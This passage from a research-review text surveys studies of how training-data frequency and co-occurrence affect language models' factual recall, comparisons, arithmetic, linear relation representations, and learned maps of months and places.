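Which position the model prefers depends on the question, perhaps because of its wording. Even at the end of training, swapping the order of the two universities changed the model's answer about student numbers for more than a third of pairs.

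Later in training, models rely less on frequency when choosing which country to name, but frequency still matters for recalling facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked factual recall across six checkpoints of an OLMo model and found that the link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appeared early and grew stronger.

### Whether models can tell how common a name is

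A model can favour common names only if its parameters reflect how common they are. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can also report how common a name is. They used two later OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens of their training text. From random samples of people, places, organisations, artworks and products, they kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common names of each type, 2,000 in all.

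They asked the models to rate each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000. They also asked which of two names was more popular, and turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a name with score s is chosen over one with score t with probability s/(s + t). The table shows the larger model's rank correlations with the counts, averaged over the five types. The first row shows the same correlation for Wikipedia page views.

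| | All names | Rarest | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Model's ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Model's choices between two names | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations for all names are high partly because the sample contains only the two extremes. Within each extreme, the model's choices still correlated more strongly with the counts than page views did. The smaller model's choices correlated less with the counts than the larger one's (0.737 over all names).

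Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow their training text more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing the judgments directly with the page views, but they report only how the judgments and page views each correlate with the counts. The evidence shows that these models can estimate fairly well how common a name is, but not that they use this estimate when comparing countries by size.

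### Finished models that know the numbers

A model can give the correct areas of two countries and still choose the wrong one when asked which is larger. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare quantities such as river lengths, building heights and city populations, and also asked for each number separately. Ranking by those numbers would have given considerably better answers than the models' direct choices. The smallest models' choices were barely better than guessing.

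To find out what else affected the choices, they selected questions so that each clue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other clues. They then divided a model's accuracy when a clue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the clue pointed to the wrong one. For example, accuracies of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 1.2. The order of the names had the largest effect, with a ratio of nearly 2 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of all sizes. A name's association with words such as "longest" had the smallest effect, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15.

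For the smallest models, the clues predicted the choices better than the models' numerical estimates did. The largest models relied more on their estimates, especially when the two values were far apart or the estimates were accurate. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that only the larger OLMo-2 models relied on more than position. It also shows that knowing the numbers isn't enough. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce numbers to support it.

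Fame can also mislead models in multiple-choice questions. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, changed only the wrong options in 874 questions. When all three wrong options were more famous than the right one, instead of chosen at random, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

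Some smaller open models, such as Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, did no worse with the famous options, possibly because a famous name unrelated to the question is easy to rule out. Abdallah and colleagues also report a correlation of about −0.86 between being right and choosing a famous option. Most of that correlation comes from the test's design, because if every wrong option is more famous than the right one, even a model that guesses at random chooses a more famous option whenever it is wrong.

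### Arithmetic on common numbers

In arithmetic, the frequency of the numbers in the question affects how well a model handles them. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave GPT-J sums and unit conversions, and counted how often the numbers appeared in its training text, the Pile. GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. They summarised the pattern with a performance gap:

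Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

The table shows results for prompts with eight worked examples. For multiplication and addition, frequency means how often the first number appears. For the conversions, it means how often the number appears within a few words of the unit, such as "years".

| Task | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
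| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end, and once GPT-J could do this, frequency no longer mattered. Similarly, frequency lost most of its influence on answers about countries once a model had learned the correct comparison. But Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the other gaps. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 83, so part of the multiplication gap probably reflects difficulty. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the frequency of numbers in training text among the main causes of arithmetic errors, citing a 2023 study in which frequency predicted accuracy far better than model size did.

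Models show a similar but smaller bias with digits. Benford's law, which describes many sets of real-world figures, gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in OLMo-2's training text follow this pattern closely. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral 7B often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, where 10% would be correct, and underused 8 and 9. The first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was even more skewed towards small digits, much as OLMo-2 early in training names the more common country before it can compare areas.

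Shao and colleagues traced the preference to a small group of neurons in the later layers, and switching these off corrected some of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the neurons cause errors. The evidence that the training text caused the preference is weaker, because nobody trained a model on text with evenly distributed digits to see whether the preference would disappear.

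## How often a country and its capital must appear together

A model could store each country's capital as a separate fact, or it could use one procedure to find any country's capital. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for such procedures in three open models and found that a simple one reliably forms for a relation once its pairs of names have appeared together about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average in the training text, depending on the model.

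### One matrix for every country

When a transformer reads "The capital of France is", a middle layer holds a vector s for "France". The last layer produces a vector o, from which the model computes the next word, "Paris". Many layers of complicated calculation lie between the two. Evan Hernandez and other researchers had found that, for some relations, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

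o ≈ W s + b

W is a matrix, a table of numbers that can stretch and rotate a vector, and b is a fixed offset. The same W and b must work for France, Japan and Peru. If W left the vector unchanged, the formula would add the same offset to every country's vector, as in word2vec analogies. Researchers call the pair W and b a linear relational embedding.

Merullo and colleagues compute W from only eight examples of a relation. For each example, they measure how a small change to each number in s changes each number in o, and they average these measurements. They set b to the average of o − Ws. The entries of W tend to be too small, so they multiply the matrix by a constant chosen for each relation.

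Merullo and colleagues check the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same word as the full model. Early in training, a model often gives the same word for every input, which is easy to imitate, so they mostly use the other measure, causality. They run the formula backwards to work out, for example, how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Causality is the share of such changes that work.

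### The thresholds

The tests covered 24 relations, such as companies' chief executives and people's mothers. For two OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues reconstructed the training passages in order and counted a pair whenever both names appeared in the same passage. Searching two trillion tokens for about 10,000 names took 900 processors about a day. For GPT-J, they counted the documents in the Pile that contained both names.

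A relation's causality correlated more strongly with how often its pairs appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 times for the one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Larger models thus seem to need fewer examples, which fits Smith and colleagues' formula for recalling references. But this comparison covers only three models, and GPT-J was trained on different text.

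The thresholds held at every stage of training. Some relations already had a working formula at the first OLMo checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens. For the larger OLMo model, 1,000 joint appearances by that point means one every ten training steps, compared with about one every 400 steps over two trillion tokens. The total number of joint appearances seems to matter more than how frequently they occur, although the relations that reached the threshold early also involve the most common names.

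The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they don't show how often one particular country and capital must appear together. A model can also answer correctly without reaching them. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time after a few worked examples. Causality for this relation was only 44%, so the model had evidently learned most of these facts without a single simple formula that covered them all.

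A formula that gives the correct capitals is better evidence of a relation than a single correct answer, because it applies the same calculation to every country. But it presumably extracts the capital from a vector in which earlier layers have gathered facts about the country. It can't supply the capital of a country that the model has learned nothing about.

### Estimating what is in undisclosed training text

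If pairings leave a trace inside a model, researchers might use it to estimate how often a name appeared in text they cannot see. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to predict a name's frequency from causality, faithfulness and the model's own probabilities. They fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J without using counts from GPT-J's training text. They always tested it on names from a relation left out of the fitting.

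For the object of a fact, such as "The Beatles" for John Lennon, 65% of the program's predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Using only the model's probabilities and accuracy gave 42%, and always predicting the average gave 31%. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the three figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. The program was little better than always predicting the average at estimating how often two names appeared together.

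| Fact | Name to be counted | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park's country | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Brazil's language | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
| Arcturus's constellation | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The method needs access to a model's internals, so it could help with models whose developers publish the parameters but not the training text. Its two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, depending on which son is in the question, so a single estimate is not very reliable.

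### How a fact gains and loses probability

Counting how often a fact appears over a whole training run doesn't show what happens to it between appearances. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this directly by resuming the training of OLMo from saved checkpoints and inserting passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted each passage once, or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either in identical words or paraphrased, and then continued training on ordinary text.

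The probability of the right words jumped each time the passage appeared and then faded, but not completely, so the gains built up. Identical repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but those gains also faded faster. By step 2,000, identical repeats and paraphrases had reached similar levels.

If R is the share of the gain that remains, its decline between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last peak follows this rule:

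R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for repeated passages and 0.21 for paraphrased ones when the test used the original sentence, and 0.20 and 0.15 when questions combined several sentences of a passage. After 1.5 trillion tokens, the advantage of paraphrases was mostly gone, and on the combined questions it had reversed (0.16 for repeated passages and 0.19 for paraphrased ones).

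The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the one-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models do better because they learn more each time a fact appears. Models further along in training gained no more per appearance than earlier ones, so longer training seems to help because the model sees each fact more times.

Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", the interval after which the whole gain from seeing a fact has faded. If a fact appears less often than that, the model starts again each time and never learns it, however long training lasts. This would help explain the poor results on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues reported. But Chang and colleagues estimated the interval by extending a fitted line far beyond the steps they observed, and they expect it to vary with the type of fact.

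Such experiments need the training text and the saved checkpoints. In Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025), one of the researchers, Minjoon Seo, points out that the developers of other models of similar quality publish neither.

### Tracking the facts in Wikipedia

Invented facts are easy to track in training text because their names appear nowhere else. Real names are harder to track because "Buffalo" may mean a city or a football team, and a text may call the team "the Bills" or "they". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing each refers to. They then trained 12 models with 170 million to one billion parameters on one to six passes through that text alone.

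The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the largest model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views or counts of either name alone. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly more accurate on the rest. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern with page views.

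Gottesman and colleagues also compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The model learned more of the frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, 5.2% went from right to wrong, while 8% of those that appeared one to ten times went from wrong to right. The model probably forgot more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the models answer only 7.4% of questions correctly overall, against 66% of those about frequent pairings.

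The facts called "rare" here are also common by Merullo and colleagues' thresholds. The 20,000 steps cover about 650 million tokens, and a fact that appears one to ten times in that much text would appear about 3,000 to 30,000 times in the two trillion tokens that OLMo was trained on.

Frequent facts that the model got right were somewhat more likely to have both names spelled out in the passages, rather than replaced by a pronoun or a description. Strong pairings also made facts harder to override with a false statement in the prompt. Given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", an early checkpoint often continued with "Rome", and it repeated the false answer for 58% to 78% of such prompts, depending on the group of facts. After about one full pass through Wikipedia, facts whose names often appear together had become harder to override, while facts with weaker pairings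 stayed easier to change.

### Changing the training text

Like Kang and Choi's results, the thresholds found by Merullo and colleagues and the counts in *LMEnt* are correlational, so they can't show whether joint appearances cause correct answers. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate the causal effect of such counts from existing models and data, without retraining. They concluded that co-occurrence counts influence predictions, and took this as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics. Such estimates depend on accounting for everything else that affects both the counts and the answers.

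Retraining avoids that problem. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models and chose facts that the models were about to learn, such as that Picasa is a product of Google. In the next stretch of training text, they replaced every document that named both the subject and the object of a fact with an unrelated document. They then trained the one-billion-parameter model on the altered text for 500 steps and the seven-billion-parameter model for 150. They repeated each run five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

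Without the joint appearances, the models learned fewer of the chosen facts, but their accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of a rule that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models stopped learning the chosen facts completely. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when removing only the joint appearances. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Moving joint appearances from later to earlier in the training text helped the models learn facts sooner, though never all of them.

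The results show that a model doesn't need to see the two names together just before it learns a fact. The earlier training text was unchanged, though, so the model may still need to have seen them together at some point. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the joint appearances from the whole collection, accuracy on well-documented facts fell sharply.

Many exam questions don't involve two names whose appearances together can be counted. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced or added the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and its answer. The table shows the larger model's accuracy when a keyword search selected the documents. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and the other two tests cover science.

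| Questions and training text | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to be learned, original text | 84.8% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| The same, best matches replaced | 46.8% | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| Not yet learned, original text | 13.6% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| The same, best matches added | 53.7% | 34.5% | 59.4% |

A method that compares documents by meaning had a smaller effect in every case, possibly because the documents it found were less useful. Many documents that either method found did not contain enough information to answer the question, which limits what the experiment can show about where the remaining accuracy comes from.

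Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that this accuracy could come from earlier text, from facts that link the two names through other documents, or from pairings of other words that the model represents similarly. Research on how models represent the calendar shows how the third explanation could work.

### A calendar from pair counts

Months that are close together in the year appear together more often in text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that January appears more often with February and December than with August in Wikipedia. Inside language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives this circle from the co-occurrence counts, assuming that the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are.

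To see why, suppose each season has a PMI of 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −2 with the opposite one. Word-vector programs find vectors whose products (multiply matching coordinates, then add) come close to the PMI scores. Two coordinates per vector are enough to match all sixteen scores.

| | Vector | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | (1.41, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
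| Summer | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Autumn | (−1.41, 0) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Winter | (0, −1.41) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The four vectors lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the scores say nothing about order except how often pairs of words appear together. With twelve months, the solution also contains waves that go round the circle two, three or more times a year. If pairings fall off exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is approximately

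aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly they fall off. The wave that goes round once is the largest, so the two main directions show a circle. Years of history don't repeat, and the same calculation gives them an open curve. For US states, the main directions vary slowly across the map. The researchers found these shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

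They then removed all the counts for pairs of months from the table and computed the vectors again. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a common verb, still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern, so seasonal words still place each month in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

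Deleting the documents that pair two names can therefore leave much of the evidence in place. This probably applies better to Paris, which appears with many of the same words as France, than to the birthplace of a little-known person. However, an earlier study, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, found that standard word-vector models could rebuild a map only if the names of the cities appeared together. A model that stores individual passages could do so without this. The difference from the earlier study may depend on how many other words in the text carry the same information.

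Prieto and colleagues studied what happens when a network has too little room to store words separately. They gave it a list showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a piece of Wikipedia text, and trained it to compress the list into as few as 200 numbers and then recover the original. Words that share this space interfere with one another, as facts do in Smith and colleagues' account. They show that this interference can be useful when the words tend to appear together. For example, "December" in a text makes "Christmas" more likely, so the overlap between the two helps the network recover "Christmas". The network recovered "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word in the list, but did better on 81% of the real texts that contained it. The months formed a circle here too. Because the network compresses word lists and doesn't predict text, these results show what pair counts can produce,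 but not how a language model uses them.

### Maps, dates and what a probe shows

Word counts can also help map cities. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language encodes geographical information*, measured how similar the contexts of 50 US city names were in newspaper text. They used these similarities to place the cities on a plane, and the positions correlated with the cities' actual longitudes and latitudes.

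Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found something similar in Llama-2. They fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts a place's coordinates or a person's dates from the model's internal vector for the name. They described the results as "the basic ingredients of a world model". An obvious check on this inference is to fit the same probe to vectors that contain only word statistics. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already found that word2vec often predicted coordinates with a smaller error than BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

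Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this check on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The table covers the same 5,984 places and 4,707 historical figures throughout. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
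| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors come from counting which words appear around links to an article. On R² they match Pythia for places and come close to Llama-2 for dates. Barenholtz concludes that a probe's success can't show whether the vectors contain a model of the world or only associations between words. Most of the language models' advantage over plain word vectors is in choosing the right country or century. A rule that used only each place's country would score 0.96 or more. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, the probe located that continent's places less accurately than guessing their average position, whichever vectors it used.

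The conclusion holds for the probes, but the comparison somewhat favors the word statistics. Each article vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. Pythia's typical error was also about half that of the article vectors, despite a nearly identical R². Neither kind of probe tests whether a language model uses its map when it answers a question.

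Co-occurrence might also teach a model whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that notices one false claim could then better predict the next. A very small transformer, trained on artificial text with this property, memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear formula could separate true from false statements in its internal state. The paper's evidence from real text is weaker. In news articles, two events were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance predicts, but this label means that the article reports an event as not having happened, not that the article makes a false claim.

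A network can also learn a map without relying on co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were associated more than any others. The network still learned a map, and a probe fitted on some cities located the others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the network's vectors that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The network had learned coordinates because the task required them. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape found inside a model matches the pattern of what appears together in its training data. They expect this to be harder in large language models, where co-occurrence and the demands of the task may both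 be at work.
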